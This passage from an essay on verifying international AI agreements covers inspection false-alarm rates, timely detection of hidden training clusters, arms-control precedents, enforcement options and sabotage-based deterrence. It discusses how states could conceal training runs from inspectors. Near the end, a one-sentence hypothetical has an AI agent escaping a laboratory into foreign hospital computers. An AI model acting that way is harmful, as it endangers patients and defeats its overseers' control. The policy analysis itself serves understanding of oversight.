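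As with jobs inside a data centre, most alarms will be false when violations are rare. If one of a country's 1,000 such sites is a hidden AI cluster, a test that correctly classifies 95 per cent of hidden clusters and 95 per cent of other sites will usually flag about 51. If the agreement allows seven inspections a year, the chance of visiting the hidden cluster is about 13 per cent. Improving the detection rate from 95 to 99 per cent would hardly help, but cutting the false alarm rate from 5 to 0.5 per cent would leave about six suspects, and inspectors could visit them all.

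Nuclear diplomacy has failed partly over the number of inspections. Daley recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismologists couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but Moscow feared that inspectors would spy. Neither number came from a technical calculation. The treaty the two governments signed later that year did not ban underground tests. Three inspections instead of seven would cut the chance of finding the AI cluster from 13 per cent to about 6.

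A verification system with many false alarms can collapse even if it rarely misses a real violation. Each mistaken inspection gives foreigners needless access to a factory or military site, which the host's generals will object to, and makes the accusing government look foolish or hostile. After many false alarms, officials may ignore a real one. If they instead treat every serious alarm as a breach, they may end an agreement that everyone was keeping. If the chance of that mistake were 10 per cent a year, the agreement would have about a 35 per cent chance of lasting ten years.

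Opponents of an agreement can also exploit the uncertainty. During the test-ban debate, some argued that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. Daley stresses that the method was real, but its practicality depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents chose the assumptions that made cheating look easy. He expects the same with AI, where anyone can describe a hypothetical evasion and demand more intrusive checks. Those checks would make the other side more afraid of espionage, so it would offer less access, which would leave more uncertainty.

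Requiring two kinds of evidence before an inspection would reduce false alarms. If power records and network measurements each wrongly flagged 5 per cent of innocent sites, and their errors were independent, both would flag only 0.25 per cent. If each method alone caught 95 per cent of real violations, requiring both would lower that to about 90 per cent, which is a good trade. The errors won't be fully independent, since a data centre that runs climate simulations may look like an AI cluster on both measures. Daley also proposes that experts from both sides test the methods together and publish their error rates before negotiators take fixed positions. A government that had agreed in advance to expect three false alarms a year would have less reason to treat the first as an insult.

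### Finding a violation in time

Pessimists argue that small hidden sites will eventually be enough to train a dangerous model. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searching for hidden chips is the part of verification most likely to fail as the computing power needed for such a model falls. If it does fail, inspectors will see only the chips that states choose to show them. *Introducing Plan A*, which is far more hopeful about an agreement, also accepts that once an ordinary university's equipment can train a dangerous model, almost anybody could be hiding enough equipment to do it.

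The reply is that verification doesn't have to find every violation. It has to find one before the cheat gains a decisive advantage, meaning a lead so large that others can no longer catch up or resist, and while there is still time to respond. Inspectors of nuclear material work to a similar standard, called timely detection, which ties the speed of their checks to the time that a state would need to make a bomb. For AI it can be written as

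time to detect + time to respond < time to a decisive advantage

If inspectors find the cluster of 10,000 H100s after six months, it will have completed about three-fifths of its 10²⁶ FLOP training run. The other parties can then demand that the run stop, and they might also have to demand the partly trained weights.

Two estimates of the available time differ widely. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, a secret project with 1.5 per cent of the chips would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. In Gan's example, two countries pause development of stronger models while their stocks of chips keep growing. If the follower secretly resumes at the start of the pause, it catches up with the leader in 12 months. If it waits two years, it needs only 5.7 months because it has more chips. Gan calculates that once the catch-up time falls below about 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months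 into the pause, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the countries gain from the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring would postpone that point to month 31.8, while doubling it would make the agreement unworkable from the start.

Giving China chips in exchange for its cooperation could make violations harder to deter. In Gan's illustrative calculation, a follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. These figures depend on assumed payoffs.

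Much of the difference between a year and a decade comes from how many chips the cheat uses. Gan's follower uses its national stock, while the AI Futures Project's secret project has only the chips that inspectors missed. The rest depends on how much progress slows when chips are scarce. Gan assumes that quadrupling the number of research chips only doubles the pace. A project with 1.5 per cent of a country's chips would then do its own research about an eighth as fast, so a year's work would take eight years. If the pace were proportional to the number of chips, it would take 67 years. If good ideas mattered far more than chips, it might take little more than a year.

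Whether inspectors could catch a secret project in time depends mostly on how quickly AI could speed up its own development without many more chips. If progress continues to need huge clusters, inspectors could miss a small site for months and still find it in time. But if AI researchers running on a few thousand chips could make years of progress in weeks, no inspection schedule would be fast enough. In Gan's model, which includes some of this acceleration, AI at full speed takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the distance from automating programmers to surpassing the best human scientists, and only three months to cover the second. A government that discovered a secret project at the halfway point would therefore have far less time to respond than the project had taken to get there.

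China's experience is only a partial guide to how much a chip shortage would slow a secret project. Chinese developers trail by months despite a large shortage, which suggests that scarcity slows a follower less than the chip numbers imply. But they have had American models to learn from. A secret project trying to take the lead would have no one to copy once it passed the frontier, so its shortage of chips would probably matter more after that point.

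## What does arms control show about states that cheat, leave or never join?

Governments have not yet had to decide what to do about a secret training run found by inspectors under an AI agreement, but they have repeatedly faced similar decisions under arms control treaties since the 1960s. Some states cheated while inspectors were in the country, some left treaties openly, and several important ones never signed.

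### Cheating from inside

The 1963 nuclear test ban left out underground explosions because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on yearly inspections. The treaty covers tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. Both then carried out most of their tests underground. An AI agreement that limited only what satellites can see might lead developers to use smaller buildings.

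An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods for monitoring nuclear tests. Daley takes this as evidence that joint testing of such methods can come before political agreement. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 adopted many of the group's methods. The treaty has never entered into force, because the United States, China and several other required states haven't ratified it, but its sensors have detected all six North Korean nuclear tests.

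The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly expanded its own programme, partly through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug developer and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only in 1989, when the director of a Biopreparat institute defected to Britain. Ken Alibek, who had helped to run Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the Americans had a secret programme too. Inspections might have exposed the Soviet programme and corrected that belief.

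Negotiators tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Daley mentions disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls. All three would come up again in talks about AI.

Iraq cheated on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) even though IAEA inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material that it declared. It worked on enriching uranium at undeclared facilities, some of them in the same Tuwaitha complex that inspectors were visiting. The inspectors discovered the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

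In response, the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol in 1997. States that accept it disclose much more about their nuclear industry and let inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice and take samples from surfaces and soil. But each state has to accept the protocol separately, and Iran has never ratified it. AI inspectors who can visit only declared data centres could repeat the mistake made at Tuwaitha, accounting for every chip in one building but missing those in the building next door.

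Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and foreign ships had taken the last of them out of the country by June 2014. Investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017 and 2018. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that Syria lost some of its rights under the convention as a result. Syria broke the treaty, but it gave up most of a large stockpile, so even an agreement with a dishonest government can be worth having.

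### Leaving

Inspectors caught North Korea early. It had joined the NPT in 1985, and in 1992 the IAEA's first measurements didn't match the amount of plutonium it had declared. The agency asked to see two more sites, and in 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. A deal with the United States kept it in the treaty for a while. When that deal broke down, North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

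The NPT requires states to give three months' notice before withdrawing. This has given diplomats some time, because a state still needs to produce nuclear material and build a weapon. But an AI developer with 100,000 H100s could complete three training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. A state could also import chips while complying with an AI agreement, then leave once it had enough. The agreement would therefore need rules for those chips, such as keeping them under inspection after the state withdraws.

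The United States was the first to leave the 2015 nuclear deal, which limited Iran's uranium enrichment in return for sanctions relief. Trump withdrew in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly found Iran within the limits. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a disarmament research centre at Sweden's Uppsala University, notes that the parties had made the deal a political agreement so that it wouldn't need the US Senate's approval. Senate approval might not have saved it, since American presidents withdrew in 2002 and 2019 from two arms control treaties that the Senate had approved. Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask what would stop the United States from leaving an AI agreement too.

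Iran stayed within the limits for about another year and then exceeded them in steps. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that by June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, when the deal's limit was 3.67 per cent. With further enrichment, that would be enough for about ten bombs.

On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors were due there the next day. Israel attacked before they arrived, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), and the United States later joined the attack. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (2026). Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites ever since, and nobody outside the country knows where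 the uranium is. The IAEA doesn't know exactly where the Isfahan plant is either, and Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes growing alarm at the agency.

The IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September 2026. Two months later, Iran, Russia and China said that full inspections could resume only after attacks and threats against Iran had ended, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. Iran denies that it wants a bomb, and missing evidence doesn't prove that it has hidden the material for one. The strikes set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but they also caused inspectors to lose track of the material it already had.

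Inspections under New START stopped before the treaty's limits ended. The treaty capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed warheads each and let each side inspect the other's bases. The two governments stopped inspections during the pandemic. Russia refused to restart them in 2022 and suspended the treaty in February 2023, citing American support for Ukraine, according to a fact sheet by NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks. The dispute had nothing to do with missile counts, and a crisis over Taiwan could end inspections of data centres just as easily.

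Russia kept to the treaty's limits, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now*, and offered to keep to them for a year after the treaty expired. Trump turned the offer down. RFE/RL, a US government-funded broadcaster, quotes a critic who thought Washington should never have observed the limits without demanding that inspections resume. Satellites can still count silos and submarines, though, so both sides had some information about each other's forces. A government that lost its inspectors in a Chinese data centre would have much less information.

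The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed only one extension, of five years, which the two governments had already used. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) notes that the expiry left the two arsenals without legally binding limits and with no negotiations under way. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports that Xi proposed a crisis communication mechanism for the three largest nuclear powers at the Shenzhen summit in November, but the leaders announced no new limits.

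### Who inspects whom

Individual cases say little about what is typical. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, looked for patterns in the Alva Myrdal Centre's database of arms control agreements. They took 99 verification mechanisms from 33 treaties dated between 1959 and 2015, and sorted them by who did the inspecting: the parties themselves, a new organisation that the treaty created, or an existing organisation. They report three findings:

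- **The number of parties goes with the type of inspector.** In treaties between two states, the parties inspect each other in 95 per cent of mechanisms. In treaties with more members, an organisation inspects in 47 per cent.
- **Protection for spy satellites appears in two-party treaties.** The database contains ten clauses that forbid interference with the other side's national technical means and seven that forbid concealment. All 17 are in treaties between two states.
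- **Organisations use remote monitoring far more.** They use cameras, seals and sensors at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspect each other.

If this pattern holds, the United States and China would probably inspect each other at first and need a separate organisation once many other states joined. But two states can also create a joint agency, as Argentina and Brazil did in 1991. They were rivals with secret nuclear programmes, and neither belonged to the NPT at the time. The agency's Argentine inspectors visit Brazilian sites and vice versa.

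The second finding looks overstated. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe had more than twenty members, and it also forbids interference with national technical means. A multilateral AI treaty with such a clause would therefore have a precedent.

The study came from a two-day research event, and no journal has reviewed it. *Who Watches?*, a companion analysis from the same event by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, attributes the same 99 mechanisms to 31 agreements instead of 33. More importantly, the database records what treaties provide for, not whether inspections caught anyone cheating. The 47 per cent figure also comes from a small sample (18 of the 38 mechanisms in larger treaties).

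Verification is less common than the famous treaties suggest. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly 40 per cent of 128 agreements had no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade. Wan and colleagues think strong inspections need some trust at a time when both sides feel vulnerable. Washington and Beijing may feel vulnerable, but they have little trust in each other.

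### How far does the comparison with AI go?

Daley draws on work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compare missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is large, stays in one place and is used only for missiles. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of trade secrets. AI chips fall between the two, because a large training cluster is almost as easy to see as a silo but its purpose is as hard to determine as a fermenter's.

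Sarin has no civilian use, so an inspector who finds it has found a violation, but one who finds AI chips still has to learn what they are being used for.

American companies own most of the world's AI chips, whereas governments own most nuclear weapons sites. Private ownership need not prevent inspection, since chemical inspectors already visit private factories. Hiring inspectors may be a bigger problem. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put an international inspector's pay at $80,000 to $130,000 a year and a senior AI engineer's at $500,000 to $3 million. A hundred inspectors at $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, about 4 per cent of the cost of the hardware in the cluster planned for ByteDance in Malaysia. Governments could afford that, but an inspector who hopes to work for an AI company afterwards may be reluctant to offend one.

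Russian agents used a Novichok nerve agent in England in March 2018, but the Chemical Weapons Convention's updated list of controlled chemicals, which included Novichoks, did not take effect until June 2020, 27 months later. If training methods improved threefold a year, a delay that long would make a FLOP limit about 12 times weaker (3^2.25 ≈ 12). An AI agreement would therefore have to let a technical body change the limits without a new round of diplomacy.

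Ships could carry away Syria's declared chemicals and inspectors could watch workers destroy them, but nobody can prove that a state has deleted every copy of an AI model, because the weights fit on a few disks. Arms control can sometimes reverse a violation years later, but an AI agreement has to prevent the model from being trained or stolen.

### What can other states do about a violation?

The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a UN Security Council resolution, so any of them can stop the Council from punishing it or a friendly state. However, many responses don't need the Council's approval.

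| Response | Who decides | Can a Security Council veto block it? | Effect on a state that makes its own chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for clarification or an extra inspection | A member or the agreement's technical body | No, if the agreement grants the power | Much the same as on any other state |
| Suspension of benefits | A vote of the members | No, if the agreement grants the power | Small if the main benefit is chips |
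| Supply cut-off | Governments of the supplying countries | No | Slow; manufacturing tools and memory matter most |
| Sanctions on third countries | A government whose market or currency others need | Only if they are UN sanctions | Limited, and it can retaliate |
| Sabotage or force | Usually one government or a few | It can block UN authorisation, but can't stop the attack | Can destroy chips and factories, but not every copy of a model |

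Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of another, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. This rule favours the accuser, yet no member has ever demanded an inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think states hesitate to accuse a country with a powerful protector. They would let unusual readings from power grids or cloud services trigger an inspection automatically. No state would have to make an accusation, but false alarms could send inspectors to many innocent sites.

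**Suspending benefits.** Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 87 to 15 in April 2021 to suspend Syria's voting rights. Russia voted against the suspension but had no veto. The penalty was mild and came four years after the first of the attacks that prompted it. For AI, Daley suggests escalating consequences, such as more frequent inspections and then suspending access to each other's markets. Losing market access would hurt China more than losing the Nvidia chips it already turns away.

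The 2015 deal with Iran got round the Security Council veto more cleverly. Any participant could trigger the return of UN sanctions, which would come back after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to restore sanctions but not to block them. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. Russia and China refused to recognise them, which shows that a procedure for bypassing a state's veto can't make that state cooperate.

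The few countries that make AI chips and chipmaking equipment could stop selling to a violator without asking the UN. They would need to avoid the consensus rule used by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* mentions accusations that Russia, a member, has blocked updates to the group's control lists. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would work best if a member under investigation had no vote on its own supplies.

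A cut-off wouldn't disable the chips a state already has. If everybody else's computing power grew 2.5-fold a year and the violator's didn't grow, its relative computing power would fall to 40 per cent of its original level after one year and 16 per cent after two. China would fall behind more slowly, because Huawei would keep producing chips. Falling behind might be enough of a penalty for a state that wants to stay competitive for years, but the cut-off would do little to stop a single forbidden training run.

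**Sanctions on third countries.** After leaving the Iran deal, the United States threatened to sanction foreign companies that kept doing business in Iran. The French oil company Total gave up a large gas project there in 2018, although European law barred it from complying with the American sanctions. Chinese refiners, which had less to lose in the United States, kept buying Iranian oil. An AI coalition could probably deter a Malaysian data centre operator from serving a violator, but would have less influence over a Chinese one.

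In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own monitoring team later that year. It can publish evidence, but it lacks the UN's authority. A coalition could prepare a similar team to monitor an AI agreement in case it loses access to the official one.

**Sabotage and force.** MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, starts with diplomacy and sanctions but then lets members disrupt a dangerous project by other means. International law allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, but governments have often attacked anyway. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and some historians think this drove Iraq into the larger secret programme that inspectors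 found ten years later. Around 2010 a computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed roughly 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, which Iran then replaced. Such attacks can delay a project, but they give the attacked state a strong reason to hide its next one better.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of sabotage could restrain states even without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they call this "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. In their account, rival states would sabotage any state's attempt to use AI to dominate the others, and because states would expect this, none would try. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the great powers are already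 close to this situation.

The argument has four premises. A rival's success, or its loss of control over a very capable system, must threaten other states badly enough to justify an attack. Those states must notice the project in time. They must be able to stop or delay it by hacking the training run, cutting its power or, as a last resort, bombing the data centre. And the developer's government must believe that they would act.

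The first and third premises can be put into a simple condition. Let *H* be the harm that a state expects from its rival's project, *s* the chance that sabotage would prevent it, and *C* the expected cost of the attack, including retaliation. Attacking pays only if

*s* × *H* > *C*

If a state puts the expected harm from a rival's AI at 100 and sabotage has a 30 per cent chance of success, an attack is worthwhile only if its downsides add up to less than 30. A government that thinks a rival's AI could overturn the balance of power might accept even the risk of war. One that sees AI mainly as an economic tool, as Scott Kennedy says the Chinese do, would rarely find an attack worthwhile.

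Critics mainly doubt that states would know when to act. A nuclear launch is a clear event, while an AI project becomes more capable gradually, partly through new ideas that satellites cannot detect. A state might attack a harmless project or wait until a dangerous one had finished. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, warned in 2025 that the strategy could make war more likely. Nuclear deterrence lets a state wait because it can retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, a state has to strike before its rival succeeds, so both sides would feel pressure to act early in a crisis. Dispersed training and hidden copies of the weights would also make a strike less likely to succeed.

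Defenders reply that deterrence has always worked under uncertainty, and that a developer can't be sure of keeping a secret from foreign spies when thousands of people work on its project. An attacker also doesn't need to destroy every copy of a model if it can keep the developer from improving it. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose reducing the risk of war by building data centres away from cities, agreeing on which responses would follow which actions, and giving rivals more information about large projects.

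The replies are most convincing for a huge project at a few known sites. But an agreement could inspect those sites too, and a hidden project would escape both inspectors and saboteurs. Iran is also a discouraging precedent, because years of sabotage and air strikes have not ended the dispute or established where the uranium is. Unlike Iran, China, Russia and North Korea could retaliate with nuclear weapons. A danger peculiar to software is that a training run can fail because of an ordinary fault and the developer's government may blame a foreign attack.

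MAIM would give Russia more influence over AI than its computing power does, because Russia has capable hackers and nuclear weapons. States with neither couldn't threaten anyone and would have to hope the great powers judged each other's projects correctly.

### States that never join

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, and all three have nuclear weapons. China refused to sign the 1963 test ban and tested its first bomb the next year. But it did join the NPT in 1992, 24 years after the treaty opened for signature, as one of the five states the treaty recognised as entitled to have the bomb. A state that is behind in AI may likewise prefer to catch up first and sign later.

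A coalition can penalize states that stay out by restricting their supplies. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may not trade certain chemicals with non-members, and all but four states have joined. Supply controls have worked less well for nuclear technology. India used a Canadian reactor to make the plutonium for its first nuclear explosion in 1974, and supplier countries responded by forming a group to restrict such exports. In 2008 the United States urged the group to exempt India from its main restriction, and the group did so, although India had neither signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty nor given up its bombs. A coalition that controls chip exports could weaken in the same way if a member wanted an outsider as a customer or an ally.

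How much a state outside the agreement matters depends on which states have joined. MIRI estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the limits elsewhere, it thought the next developer would need a couple of years. A coalition that included both the United States and China would control nearly all the advanced chips that Russia, Iran or North Korea could buy. If China stayed out, it could supply all three, and the coalition could do little more than the United States and its allies already do through export controls.

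States can also agree on a rule without the great powers, in the hope of shaming them. Wan and colleagues recommend this for autonomous weapons and cite the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which has 111 members but not the United States, Russia or China. They argue that the convention has damaged the reputation of countries that use cluster munitions. But members may leave if they feel threatened by a non-member. Lithuania left the convention in 2025 because it feared Russia. Lithuania and four other European states have also withdrawn from the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which Russia never joined. A government that felt threatened by a non-member's AI would have the same reason to leave an AI agreement.

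Warnings about accidents are easier to share with outsiders. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the 1986 Chernobyl disaster until Sweden detected the radiation two days later. Within five months, states adopted a convention that requires members to notify any country that a nuclear accident may affect, including non-members. The United States and China could add a similar duty to their incident channel. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory into Iranian hospital computers, a warning would protect patients and might keep Tehran from mistaking the accident for an attack.

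Members can also defend themselves without an outsider's consent. They can guard model weights against theft, fix flaws in widely used software and screen orders for synthetic DNA that could help someone make a biological weapon. These measures would also help against criminals and members that cheat. Sharing them with non-members is harder, because publishing a software fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. A coalition would probably fix the software in its own hospitals and power grids first, leaving outsiders exposed for longer.
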